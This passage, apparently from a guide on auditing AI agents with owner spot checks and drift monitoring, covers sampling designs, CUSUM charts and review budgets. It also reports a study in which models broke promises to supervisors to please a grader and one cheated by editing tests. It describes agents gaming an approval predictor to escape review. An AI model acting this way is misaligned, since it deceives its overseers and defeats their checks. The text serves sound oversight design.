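This suggests that the auditor should first draw a random sample and adjust it with the predictions, because that is easy and remains valid when the agents change. Unequal sampling rates can come later, once a few months of verdicts have shown where the owners' judgements vary most. This is not direct evidence against Neyman allocation, which keeps the draw random and weights the results, because choosing 50 fixed benchmark questions is a different problem from choosing which decisions to audit.

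Gao and colleagues' synthetic data support the same conclusion. When every method sampled at equal rates, their calculation needed 36% fewer labels than a basic form of prediction-powered inference, a much larger difference than the 10.4% from changing the rates. The comparison is rough because the two figures are for slightly different target widths and part of the 36% comes from how the intervals are built.

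### Rare disasters

An approval rate counts a ruinous contract and a $10 refund equally. If ten of the month's decisions are disastrous, a random sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including any of them, the same as for any other ten decisions. Neyman allocation makes little difference, because ten decisions hardly affect the approval rate. To find them, an auditor has to sample decisions according to how much harm they could do.

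A stakes score is an estimate of that harm, based perhaps on the money involved, the number of people affected and whether the firm could undo the decision. Suppose the auditor puts the 1,000 decisions with the highest scores in their own stratum and gives them 200 of the 400 reviews. The chance of finding a disaster then depends almost entirely on how many of the ten disasters are in that stratum.

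| Disastrous decisions in the high-stakes stratum | Chance that the owners see at least one |
|---|---|
| All 10 | 89% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 2 | 37% |
| None | 2% |

If the score misses all ten, the owners are less likely to see one than with a simple random sample, because only 200 reviews are left for the other 99,000 decisions. The margin of error on the overall approval rate also grows from 2.7 points to about 3.8. These drawbacks seem acceptable if the score is any good.

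It is hard to check whether the score catches every serious decision. Large payments are easy to score, but an agent could do as much damage with a two-line email that admits legal liability. The auditor can ask the owners to rate the seriousness of every decision they review, including the 200 sampled from the 99,000 with low scores. If any of those 200 is serious, the score is missing serious decisions. Finding none would prove little, because by the rule of three there could still be nearly 1,500 among the 99,000. The auditor can also build the score from several unrelated signs of harm, such as size, legal exposure and customer complaints, so that it misses a serious decision only when none of those signs is present.

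For the worst cases, a high chance of review may not be enough. Under an older US auditing standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies, auditors had to examine every item for which they could not justify the risk of relying on a sample. The firm could similarly have its owners review all of, say, its 50 largest contracts, and the auditor would sample only from the rest.

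### Monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors often use the amount of money as the stakes score. In monetary-unit sampling, they sample individual dollars and examine the whole payment that each selected dollar belongs to, so a payment's chance of selection is proportional to its size. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67*, which covers audits of spending from several EU funds, sets out a standard version of this method.

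Suppose the firm pays out $10 million a month and the auditor can review 100 payments. That is one review per $100,000, so the auditor reviews every payment above that amount. Say there are ten of these, worth $1.9 million together. That leaves 90 reviews for the other $8.1 million, or one for every $90,000. Assuming none of the remaining payments is larger than that, the auditor lines them up end to end, picks a random starting point within the first $90,000, and selects the payment at that point and at every 90,000th dollar after it. A $45,000 order has a 50% chance of selection and a $900 refund has a 1% chance.

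Weighting by one over these chances makes the arithmetic simple. An objection to the $900 refund represents 900/0.01, or $90,000, and an objection to the $45,000 order represents 45,000/0.5, which is also $90,000. If the owners object to one of the ten largest payments, worth $150,000, and to six of the other 90, the estimated amount they disapprove of is

150,000 + 6 × 90,000 = $690,000

or 6.9% of the money spent. The $150,000 is added as it stands, because the owners have seen every payment of that size and there is nothing to extrapolate. For the same reason, the margin of error, here about $420,000, comes only from the 90 payments drawn at random.

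Sampling decisions in proportion to the money involved estimates the share of money spent in ways the owners dislike, which can be very different from the share of decisions they dislike. Decisions that involve no payment, such as ignoring a complaint or deleting a customer record, can also do harm but would have no chance of selection, so they need a separate sample. The EU rules likewise put items with a value of zero or less in a separate group. The amounts should come from the bank, because an agent that logs a $50,000 payment as $500 would make it a hundred times less likely to be selected.

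An auditor can use both the amount and a prediction to decide which transactions to sample. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an auditor who wants to know the total misstated share and has an AI system's estimate of what fraction of each recorded transaction is wrong. If the estimates are good enough, the auditor can sample in proportion to the amount multiplied by the estimated error. If the estimates' accuracy is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues sample by amount and use the estimates only to adjust the result, so poor estimates do little harm, as with the regression estimator.

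The firm's auditor is in the second situation, because the spot check is meant to measure how good the predictor is. Sampling in proportion to amount times predicted chance of objection would almost never pick a large contract that the predictor was wrongly sure would be approved.

### Asking only when the predictor is unsure

Many AI agents already ask for approval before acting unless a model predicts with high confidence that the user would agree. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) formalizes this. A model uses a supervisor's answers about similar actions to estimate the probability that the supervisor would approve of each proposed action. The system allows the action if the probability is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the probability is below a lower threshold, and otherwise asks the supervisor.

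Ou tested the system on a simulated supervisor who became more permissive over time and then changed abruptly halfway through 1,500 decisions. Over the 940 decisions after an initial learning period, the system asked the supervisor 508 times on average, which avoided nearly half of the possible interruptions. In the validation phase, which included the abrupt change, it decided 68% of actions by itself, and 97% of those decisions were correct.

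Answers to uncertain cases were less useful for training than one would expect. With the same number of questions, a model trained on uncertain cases classified 76.5% of actions correctly, compared with 78.4% for one trained on randomly chosen cases. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but asking about uncertain cases also gave worse results in a separate test where the supervisor's tolerance never changed abruptly (80.6% compared with 83.9%).

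Ou's explanation is that once the model becomes confident about a type of action, the system stops querying the supervisor about it. If the model was wrong, or the supervisor's view later changes, the system gets no new answers to correct the model. Giving older answers less weight, as the model does, doesn't produce new ones. Ou suggests a rule that also accounts for the time since the last query, but leaves it to future work.

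The problem is more serious for an auditor. In the firm's sample, the owners objected to seven of the 300 decisions with a predicted approval above 95%, which corresponds to 1,750 objectionable decisions a month. If the auditor sent the owners only decisions with a predicted approval between 50% and 95%, the owners would see none of these. The auditor also couldn't estimate the overall approval rate, because 79% of decisions would have no chance of selection. Reviewing only the flagged cases has the same problem, but here the auditor would miss confident wrong predictions of both approval and disapproval.

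It would also give the agents a way to avoid review. An agent that learned which descriptions made the predictor confident could use them for anything it did not want the owners to see. Unequal rates create a weaker incentive to do this. Under the Neyman split for the four bins, a decision in the top stratum has a 1-in-352 chance of review, compared with 1 in 114 in the bottom stratum. Agents that moved bad decisions to the top stratum would make each one less likely to be seen, but those that were reviewed would carry proportionally more weight, so the estimate would still be unbiased.

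Gao and colleagues' method also favours uncertain cases, but its floor guarantees that a human reviews some of the confident ones. Their floor of 5% is a quarter of their average audit rate. The firm's average rate is 0.4%, so a proportional floor would be 0.1%, and the owners would review about 75 decisions from the top stratum each month. At a 2.3% objection rate, they would find one or two confident mistakes a month, which would show that such mistakes exist but would be too few to measure their rate.

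The firm can still use escalation for its original purpose of stopping doubtful actions before they happen, which a random check after the event cannot do. But the answers to escalation requests are not a substitute for the random sample.

### Keeping targeted reviews separate

Owners will always want to review some decisions outside the random sample, because a customer has complained or a number looks odd. They should review these, but the auditor must not add the results to the random sample. Suppose the owners review 100 decisions that customers complained about and object to 60. Adding these to the 34 objections in the random sample of 400 would give 94 out of 500, or 18.8%, more than twice the 8.5% rate in the random sample alone.

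The simplest solution is to draw the random sample first, from the full list, and choose the targeted cases afterwards. For every case, the auditor records whether it came from the random draw and, if so, its inclusion probability. A randomly drawn decision stays in the random sample even if a customer also complained about it. The auditor calculates the approval rate from the random sample alone and reports the targeted reviews next to it as a count, such as "60 objections in 100 complaints reviewed".

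If the auditor can define the targeted group in advance and review all of it, its results can go into the estimate. This is how the European Commission treats large payments. With every complaint reviewed and a random 400 drawn from the other 99,900 decisions, 34 objections among the 400 would give

60 + 99,900 × 34/400 ≈ 8,550 objections

The 60 cases count once each because each represents only itself. Cases that somebody picked on a hunch can't be counted this way, because they have no known inclusion probability and don't form a complete group.

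The auditor should mix the targeted files in with the random ones so that the owners cannot tell which are which, just as the predictions are hidden from them. Urgent cases are an exception, because the owners may have to see them before the month's draw.

The firm may also want to remove a case from the random sample after the verdict. If one of the 400 turns out to be a very bad mistake, a manager may argue that it was a one-off and should not be multiplied by 250. The AUASB allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after further checks have made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. The firm's auditor should be at least as strict, since the person responsible for a decision can see any objection to it as a one-off.

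Both kinds of review can be used to retrain the predictor, and the targeted ones may be especially informative because they contain so many objections. But a predictor trained on all 500 verdicts as if they were typical would learn that the owners object to nearly one decision in five. Gao and colleagues avoid this by weighting each training case by one divided by its probability of being audited. For complaints, the auditor can give each of the 100 reviewed decisions a weight of 1 and each randomly drawn decision a weight of about 250, so that the training data have roughly the same mix as the firm's decisions.

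## Noticing when a predictor has gone out of date

The firm's false approval rate of 6% describes one month. By next spring, the agents may be making different decisions, the owners may want different things, and a newer model may be making the predictions. Drift is a change over time in how well predicted approval matches real judgement. The auditor wants to notice it early without raising an alarm whenever a sample contains a few extra objections by chance.

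### Four causes of drift

The agents may start making kinds of decisions that the predictor has never seen. Suppose the firm begins selling medical devices, and decisions about them soon make up a tenth of those the predictor passes. If the owners object to 46% of these and still object to 6% of the others, the overall false approval rate rises to 10%.

The principals can change too. An owner who has lost money on generous refunds may become stricter, or someone else may buy the firm. The decisions and predictions then look the same as before, so only new verdicts can show that the predictor is out of date.

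A third possibility is that the predictor itself has changed, because the firm retrained it or the supplier replaced the underlying language model without notice.

Finally, the agents may have learned to make decisions that score well. If the firm trains its agents on predicted approval, they will tend to find the kinds of decision that the predictor overrates. Choosing the best-scoring of 20 options also favours overrated decisions, but the resulting gap between predicted and real approval stays roughly constant, whereas training can widen it.

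### Models that side with their grader

In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence that training can teach a model to satisfy whatever scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared how much a model's developers and its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during training, influence its behaviour. The two usually favour the same behaviour, so watching the model doesn't show which one it follows.

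The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the model follows its grader, the two copies will behave differently, each doing what the grader rewards in that copy's documents.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points in one training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The paper reports how often the model broke that promise.

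| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents. So its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended on what it learned about the grader, even though those documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished.

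The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. On a question of coding style, the grader's preference shifted this model's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model with similar training, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. None of the models was running a firm, but if a firm trained its agents on predicted approval, the endorsement predictor would have the same role as the grader. Agents that followed the predictor would satisfy the owners wherever it was right, and predicted approval could keep rising while real approval fell.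 This is a good reason not to train agents on scores from the same predictor used to audit them.

### Why a fresh test every month raises false alarms

The simplest way to look for drift is to test each month's sample separately. Suppose the auditor raises an alarm whenever the number of false approvals is so high that it would occur only 5% of the time at a true rate of 6%. If nothing changes for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

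1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If the auditor tests pricing, refunds, stock and complaints separately, the chance is 91%.

A stricter limit would reduce false alarms, but the auditor would also miss real changes. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%, the auditor would have to set the limit at about 37 objections among 384 predicted approvals, when 23 is normal. If the objection rate then rose to 10%, the auditor would miss it in more than one month out of three. Separate monthly tests also waste information, because three slightly bad months in a row count for no more than one.

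If the auditor instead pooled all the verdicts so far and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval every week, the chance that the interval would exclude the true rate at least once in a year would be about one in three, not one in 20. Gao and colleagues warn that such intervals generally lose their guarantee when people keep looking and decide when to stop based on what they see.

### The CUSUM chart

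A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence for a change as verdicts arrive. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, trace it to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. The auditor chooses a normal rate and a worse rate to detect, here 6% and 10%. Each time the owners judge a predicted approval, the auditor adds a score to a running sum:

objection: ln(0.10/0.06) = +0.511

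approval: ln(0.90/0.94) = −0.0435

Each score is the logarithm of how much more likely that verdict is at a 10% rate than at 6%. If the sum falls below zero, the auditor resets it to zero. If it passes a threshold, the auditor raises an alarm. The first few verdicts might go like this:

| Verdict | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | −0.04 | 0 |
| Object | +0.51 | 0.51 |
| Approve | −0.04 | 0.47 |
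| Object | +0.51 | 0.98 |

At a 6% rate, 100 verdicts lower the sum by about 1.0 on average, so the reset keeps it close to zero. At 10%, they raise it by about 1.2. The reset also prevents a year of accurate predictions from hiding a later month of poor ones.

The threshold determines how often the chart raises a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, use a threshold of ln(1/α), which guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm. For 5,000 labels (verdicts on predicted approvals), the threshold is ln(5,000) = 8.52. Wang and Xie give an approximation for the average delay in detecting a real change, which is the threshold divided by the average gain per label after the change:

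8.52 / (0.10 × 0.511 − 0.90 × 0.0435) ≈ 710 labels

At 100 labels a week, close to the firm's current rate, the alarm comes after about seven weeks. At 25 a week, it takes 28 weeks.

This threshold is much more cautious than the guarantee suggests. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculate exact figures for a chart that looks for a rise from 1% to 2.5%. Its threshold guarantees an average of only about 130 observations between false alarms, but the true average is about 29,000. The firm's chart would also raise false alarms much less often than guaranteed, only about once in half a million labels, or about once a century at 100 labels a week. If the owners can accept one false alarm a year, the auditor can lower the threshold to about 4. False alarms would then occur about every 5,000 labels on average, and the chart would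 detect the rise after about 250.

The agents keep acting while the evidence builds up. The predictor passes about 22,000 decisions a week. If the owners would object to 10% of them, that is about 2,200 decisions, nearly 900 more than before the rise.

| Threshold | Labels a week | Time to alarm | Passed decisions the owners would object to | Extra ones due to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.52 | 100 | 7 weeks | 15,800 | 6,300 |
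| 8.52 | 25 | 28 weeks | 63,000 | 25,000 |
| About 4 | 100 | 2½ weeks | 5,500 | 2,200 |
| About 4 | 25 | 10 weeks | 22,000 | 8,900 |

Reynolds reports that a chart updated after every case detects a rise substantially faster than testing cases in groups does. At the firm, a monthly test with one false alarm every two years would need about 430 labels on average to detect the rise to 10%. A CUSUM chart with the same false-alarm rate would need about 300.

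### What can mislead the chart

The calculations assume the verdicts are independent. In Mousavi and Reynolds's example, a correlation of only 0.1 between successive cases more than doubles the frequency of false alarms. The firm's verdicts could be correlated if the owners judge several decisions about one customer in a row, or if one owner is in a strict mood for a whole sitting. Drawing decisions individually and dividing each week's cases among the owners reduce the problem.

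The chart also depends on the normal rate being right. The 6% came from 384 decisions, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3.8% to 8.9%. The sum tends to rise whenever the true rate is above 7.8%, so if the rate had been 8.5% all along, the chart would eventually raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. The auditor should therefore use several months of verdicts to set the normal rate. Some objections will be random slips by the owners, which don't distort the chart as long as they stay equally common.

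Hospitals face a similar problem when their mix of patients changes. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a CUSUM chart for hospital failure rates, including a version that adjusts for each patient's risk. If the predictor gives probabilities, the firm can make a similar adjustment by using the past objection rate in each probability bin as the normal rate, so that a month with many doubtful decisions doesn't look like drift.

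A chart designed to detect a rise in objections will miss a fall, but a second chart with the rates reversed can detect it. The owners may be objecting less because the predictor has improved or because they have stopped reading carefully, and planted cases can help the auditor decide which.

### Confidence sequences

A CUSUM chart doesn't estimate the current false approval rate, and it works best if the auditor has guessed the new rate correctly. A confidence sequence is a range for the rate, updated after each verdict, that remains valid however often the auditor looks. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, define it by the condition

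P(the true rate is in *C*ₙ for every *n*) ≥ 1 − α

where *C*ₙ is the range after *n* verdicts. An ordinary confidence interval makes this promise only for a single *n* chosen in advance.

The statistician Herbert Robbins published a simple version for yes-or-no data in 1970. After *n* verdicts with *k* objections, the range contains every rate at which the chance of exactly *k* objections is greater than α/(*n* + 1). With 23 objections in 384 verdicts and α = 5%, it runs from 2.6% to 11.4%, compared with 3.8% to 8.9% for the ordinary interval. It is wider because it allows for looking at the results at any time. After a year with the same share of objections, the range would be 4.7% to 7.5%.

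One long sequence reacts slowly to a change because it averages over all the verdicts since it began. Shekhar and Ramdas solve this by starting a new sequence at every verdict and keeping all the old ones running. The auditor raises an alarm when no rate falls within every sequence's range. For example, if the sequence that began in January allows only rates below 7.5% and one that began in August allows only rates above 8%, either the rate has changed or at least one of the sequences is wrong. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations, so the auditor would set α to 1/5,000 to match the CUSUM guarantee.

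If the normal rate is known to be 6%, the confidence sequences need about 1,000 labels to detect a rise to 10%, compared with 710 for the CUSUM chart with the threshold of 8.52. The chart has an advantage here because it was designed for a rise to exactly 10%. If the rate jumped to 20%, the chart would need about 130 labels and the confidence sequences about 100.

Shin and colleagues show that a related method can work without a precise model of the data. They applied it to the margins by which the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team won or lost each game, with a threshold that allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

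### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

These methods use only the decisions that the owners have judged. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also uses the much larger set of unjudged decisions. Its method tracks a model's risk, which here could be the share of decisions on which the predictor and the owners disagree.

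The auditor first estimates the baseline risk, *R*₀, from a period when the predictor was working well, and calculates an upper limit for it, *U*₀. The running risk is the average risk over all the time steps since monitoring began. After each step, the auditor calculates a lower limit for it, *L*ₜ, from a confidence sequence. The owners also choose a tolerance, ε, for how much worse than the baseline the predictor may become. The auditor raises an alarm when

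*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε

If the running risk never exceeds the baseline by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two limits. Zhang and colleagues allowed 5% for the baseline and 20% for the running risk. Many owners would find the total of 25% too high.

To use the unjudged cases, a second model supplies a guess at the correct answer for every case. The estimated risk at each step is

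η × (apparent error rate, unjudged cases) + (real error rate, judged cases) − η × (apparent error rate, judged cases)

The apparent error rate treats the second model's guesses as correct. This is prediction-powered inference again, with η as the slope. Zhang and colleagues recalculate η at every step using only data from earlier steps, because choosing it to suit the current data would invalidate the guarantee.

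In the main experiments, each step had one human label and 15 unlabelled cases. One test monitored a small language model that answered exam questions, which became harder at step 200. The running risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using only the human labels. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with the new method and 800 with human labels alone. The gain depends on the second model, which supplies the guesses. When this was GPT-4.1, the alarm in the exam test came at about step 450.

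For a firm that collects 25 labels a week, needing 30 or 40 fewer would shorten the wait by a little over a week. The firm would also need a second model, because comparing the predictor's yes-or-no answers with themselves would always give an apparent error rate of zero. If the predictor gives probabilities, the firm could use the predictor's confidence instead of a second model. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the images, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

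A more serious drawback for the firm is that the running risk is an average that includes all the earlier good months. Suppose the predictor's error rate is 6% over a year and 5,200 labels, then rises to 10%. With a tolerance of two points, the running average would not reach 8% until the owners supplied another 5,200 labels. Even with a tolerance of one point, reaching 7% would take more than 1,700. The method suits an auditor who wants to know whether performance since launch has been acceptable. To detect a recent change, the auditor would have to restart the average regularly and divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

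### Monitoring without any verdicts

Some methods use no new human labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents one for models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data. It treats a model's uncertainty as a sign of error. It takes the share of cases where uncertainty is above a cut-off and subtracts the share that were uncertain but correct when the model was last tested against real labels. The result is a lower limit on the error rate.

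In the firm's original sample, the predictor gave 100 of the 400 decisions a probability below 95%, and its yes-or-no prediction was correct for 79 of those. So about 20% of all the predictions were uncertain but correct. If the uncertain share rose from 25% to 35%, the method would imply that at least 15% of the predictions were now wrong.

This conclusion assumes that, among decisions nobody has judged, the share the predictor is unsure about but gets right has not risen by more than the share it is confident about but gets wrong. Suppose the agents start making a new kind of decision that the predictor is unsure about but nearly always gets right. The uncertain share could reach 35% while the error rate stayed at 7%, and the alarm would be false. Schirmer and colleagues found no false alarms in a range of tests on real datasets, so the assumption can be reasonable. But the method can also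 miss a real change. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, a label-free monitor never raised an alarm during the period they studied.

Label-free monitoring is particularly poor at catching a change in the owners' standards. If they become stricter about refunds, the refunds and the predictor's confidence stay the same, so the monitor has nothing to detect. It can give early warning of unfamiliar decisions, but the firm still needs the owners' verdicts.

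### Finding the cause

To find out which kind of drift caused an alarm, the auditor needs a copy of the old predictor and a fixed set of cases from before the change, with the owners' original verdicts. These cases should be a random selection from earlier spot checks, regardless of verdict.

The owners judge the old cases again, using the same case files but without seeing their earlier answers. Mixing in new cases makes the old ones harder to recognise. If the owners normally repeat their own verdicts 90% of the time, about 20 verdicts in 200 will change through slips alone, roughly half in each direction. If clearly more verdicts change from approval to objection than the other way, this suggests that the owners have become stricter. If the firm has a new owner, the auditor can compare that person's verdicts with the previous owner's.

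The auditor also runs the old predictor on the new decisions that the owners have already judged, which needs no extra reviews. If the old predictor makes fewer mistakes than the current one, the update probably caused the extra mistakes.

| Cause | Owners judge old cases again | Old predictor on new decisions | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of decision | Usual agreement | No better than the current one | Errors mostly in unfamiliar types |
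| Owners have changed | More changes than usual, mostly in one direction | No better | Errors also in types that were fine before |
| Updated predictor | Usual agreement | Better | Current version also does worse on old cases |
| Agents have learned to score well | Usual agreement | No better, if the agents learned from its scores | Predicted approval rises in familiar types, but real approval doesn't |

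A small fixed set can easily miss a change. If the owners now object to an extra 4% of decisions, having them re-judge 200 old cases would reveal it only about one time in three. The auditor can improve the odds by checking which kinds of decision draw the new objections. If they all concern price rises, which make up a fifth of decisions, the objection rate for price rises has gone up by 20 points, and re-judging 100 old price rises should be enough to show whether the owners have changed their minds about them.

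It is harder to tell whether agents have learned to exploit the predictor or are facing more difficult decisions. One test is to build a second predictor from the owners' verdicts and never use its scores to train or guide the agents. If the two predictors agree on old decisions but the first rates new decisions of the same type much more favourably than the second does, the agents have probably learned to exploit the first. A more direct test would copy Højmark and colleagues' experiment by training two sets of agents on opposite accounts of what the predictor rewards. Putting these accounts in the agents' instructions instead would be less reliable, because some models in the study recognised such statements as a test and answered accordingly.

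Several causes can operate at once. If a new owner brought in new products and a new software supplier in the same month, none of these tests would clearly separate the causes.

### What an alarm should trigger

The auditor should first check for a simpler explanation, such as a new case-file template or a fault in the log. Meanwhile, the firm can stop relying on the predictor for decisions that are hard to reverse and send those to the owners before the agents act. Stopping everything would be excessive, since the owners would still approve of about nine in ten of the decisions the predictor passes.

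The auditor also needs a fresh random sample to measure the new error rate. Estimates based on the verdicts that set off the alarm tend to be too high, because the auditor stopped counting just when the evidence looked worst. The last time the chart's running sum was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the error rate rose, and the owners can review important decisions made since then.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If new kinds of decision have appeared, the owners can judge more of them and the firm can retrain the predictor on those judgements. If the owners have changed, keeping old verdicts in the training data may do more harm than good. The firm can reverse a bad update straight away. If the agents have learned to exploit the predictor, retraining it while they continue to learn from its scores would only give them new errors to find. The firm has to stop training the agents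 on those scores, and may have to return to an earlier version of the agents.

### Separate verdicts for retraining and validation

After the alarm, the auditor has about 710 recent verdicts, including perhaps 70 objections, and the firm will want to retrain the predictor on them. The firm can do so, but the auditor then can't use those verdicts to test the new version, as with each month's 400. A model that had memorised all 710 would make no mistakes on them but might still have a 10% false approval rate on new decisions.

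Even using verdicts just to choose between models spoils them as a test. Suppose the firm trains ten new versions, tries each on the same sample of 400 decisions and keeps the best. If all ten really have a 10% false approval rate and their errors are independent, the winner's measured rate will average about 7.6%. The firm would think it had fixed more than half of the problem, even though it had fixed none of it.

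One solution is to divide the verdicts at random before anyone reads them, for example into 500 for training and 210 for validation. But 210 verdicts give a margin of about three points around a 6% rate, which is barely enough to distinguish 6% from 10%. Decisions drawn after the retraining are a better test, because they also cover what the agents are doing now. At 100 a week, four weeks of verdicts would reduce the margin to about 2.3 points.

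A firm that retrains all the time can still test each version on new verdicts before training on them. The resulting error rate describes the series of versions the firm used. To judge the latest version alone, the auditor can count only the verdicts on decisions made since that version was installed. The CUSUM chart should also restart from zero, with a normal rate measured on the new version.

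## What human review costs and how to set the budget

If each verdict takes 15 minutes, collecting 100 a week takes about 100 hours a month, or about 33 hours for each of three owners. Ten planted cases and 40 repeats add another 12.5 hours in total. Few owners will keep that up for long unless they know what the extra precision is worth to them.

### What goes into the price of a review

If an owner's hour is worth $200, a 15-minute review costs $50. If filling in and checking the case file takes another 20 minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, that adds $20.

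Case files can contain customers' complaints, salaries and contract terms, so every extra reader is another possible leak. Utah has faced this problem in its pilots of AI systems that prescribe medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to remove patients' identities from any individual records it shares for outside validation. The firm could similarly replace customers' names with codes, but that also takes time, and the owner would no longer notice when a customer is a friend.

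Reviewing a decision afterwards delays nobody. If the agents had to wait for a verdict on each sampled decision, one customer in 250 would wait until an owner had 15 minutes free.

The owners' attention also declines as they judge more cases, so the 400th verdict of the month is probably less useful than the first. The calculation below treats all verdicts as equally good, so the number it gives is slightly too high.

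### Balancing the cost of reviews against the cost of error

More reviews cost more money but make the estimated approval rate more accurate. Let *c* be the cost of one review and *n* the number of reviews. The average squared error of the estimate is σ²/*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single verdict. At 91.5% approval, σ is √(0.915 × 0.085), or 27.9 percentage points. If an error of one point costs the owners *L* dollars, and the loss grows with the square of the error, the expected total cost is

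*cn* + *L*σ²/*n*

One more review adds *c* to the first term and takes about *L*σ²/*n*² off the second. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives

*n* = σ√(*L*/*c*)

If a review costs $50 and a one-point error loses the owners $10,000, the best *n* is 27.9 × √200, or about 394. The owners then spend about $19,700 a month on reviews and expect to lose the same amount through errors in the estimate. The two amounts are always equal at the best *n*, so owners who spend far more on reviews than they expect to lose through errors are reviewing too much.

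Including the $20 for preparing each file lowers the best number of cases to about 330. The cost of designing the template and securing the log doesn't affect this number, because the firm pays the same amount however many cases the owners read.

The loss is the hardest figure to estimate. One point is 1,000 decisions a month, so a loss of $10,000 per point is $10 for each decision the owners are wrong about. Another owner might reasonably choose $1 or $100. The table shows how this estimate changes the results when each review costs $50.

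| Loss from a one-point error | Best number of reviews | Total cost at that number | Total cost with 400 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 125 | $12,500 | $21,900 |
| $2,500 | 197 | $19,700 | $24,900 |
| $10,000 | 394 | $39,400 | $39,400 |
| $40,000 | 789 | $78,900 | $97,800 |
| $100,000 | 1,250 | $124,700 | $214,400 |

The best number of reviews grows with the square root of the loss, so a loss four times as large only doubles it. Owners whose guess at the loss is off by a factor of four in either direction pay about 25% more than necessary, and those off by a factor of ten pay about 74% more. A rough guess is therefore good enough to choose between 100 reviews and 1,000, and choosing between 380 and 420 isn't worth the effort.

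The squared loss is an assumption. Under it, a two-point error costs $40,000, four times as much as a one-point error. If a two-point error cost only twice as much, the best sample size would be about 170.

An error in the estimate also does no harm unless it changes what the owners do. Suppose they would replace the agents only if approval fell below 85%. With true approval at 91.5%, a sample of 100 would give an estimate below 85% only about 1% of the time, so 400 reviews would be a waste for that decision. Owners who use the estimate to set pay or prices benefit more from the extra precision.

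### What ten hours a month can buy

Many boards will review far fewer than 394 cases. Five directors who each give two hours a month can judge 40 cases. If they object to none, the true objection rate could still be as high as about 7%. At the firm's actual rate of 8.5%, the directors would usually object to three or four cases, and the margin of error on the approval rate would be nearly nine points.

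A board that chooses to buy only 40 reviews at $50 each is acting as if a one-point error cost it only about $100. That may be right for a small firm, but at a large one it more likely means that nobody has calculated what an error would cost.

Forty cases can still reveal a serious failure. Suppose the board decides in advance to investigate if it objects to five or more. If the true objection rate were 20%, it would investigate in about 92% of months, and at 2% in about one month in 850. At 8.5% it would investigate in only one month in four, so the rule can separate very high rates from very low ones but is much less reliable for rates in between.

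The directors should judge different cases. If all five read the same eight decisions and objected to none, the true objection rate could still be as high as 31%. Shared cases would show whether the directors agree with one another, but one or two a month would build up that evidence without using the whole budget. Over a year, 480 verdicts on separate cases give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. This is good enough for an annual report, although a yearly average could hide a few months with more objections.

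### Delegates judge many, principals judge a few

The owners can also pay others to do part of the work. In two-tier review, delegates such as experienced employees judge many cases quickly, and the owners fully judge a random subset of those cases. The auditor uses the owners' judgements to correct the delegates' verdicts, using the regression estimator from the food-aid audits.

Suppose a quick review costs $5, for five minutes of an employee's time, and a full one costs $50. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the two verdicts. With *n*₁ quick reviews and *n*₂ full ones, the variance of the corrected approval rate is

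σ²ρ²/*n*₁ + σ²(1 − ρ²)/*n*₂

More quick reviews shrink the part of the variance that the delegates can account for, and only more full reviews shrink the rest. For a fixed budget, the best ratio is

*n*₁/*n*₂ = √(ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × 50/5)

If ρ² is 0.6, this is √15, or about four quick reviews for each full one. The $20,000 that would have paid for 400 full reviews then pays for 285 full and 1,140 quick ones, which together are as informative as about 520 full reviews. The owners' share of the work falls from 100 hours to 71.

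| Squared correlation | Quick reviews per full one | Saving for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 2.4 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 3.9 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 62% |

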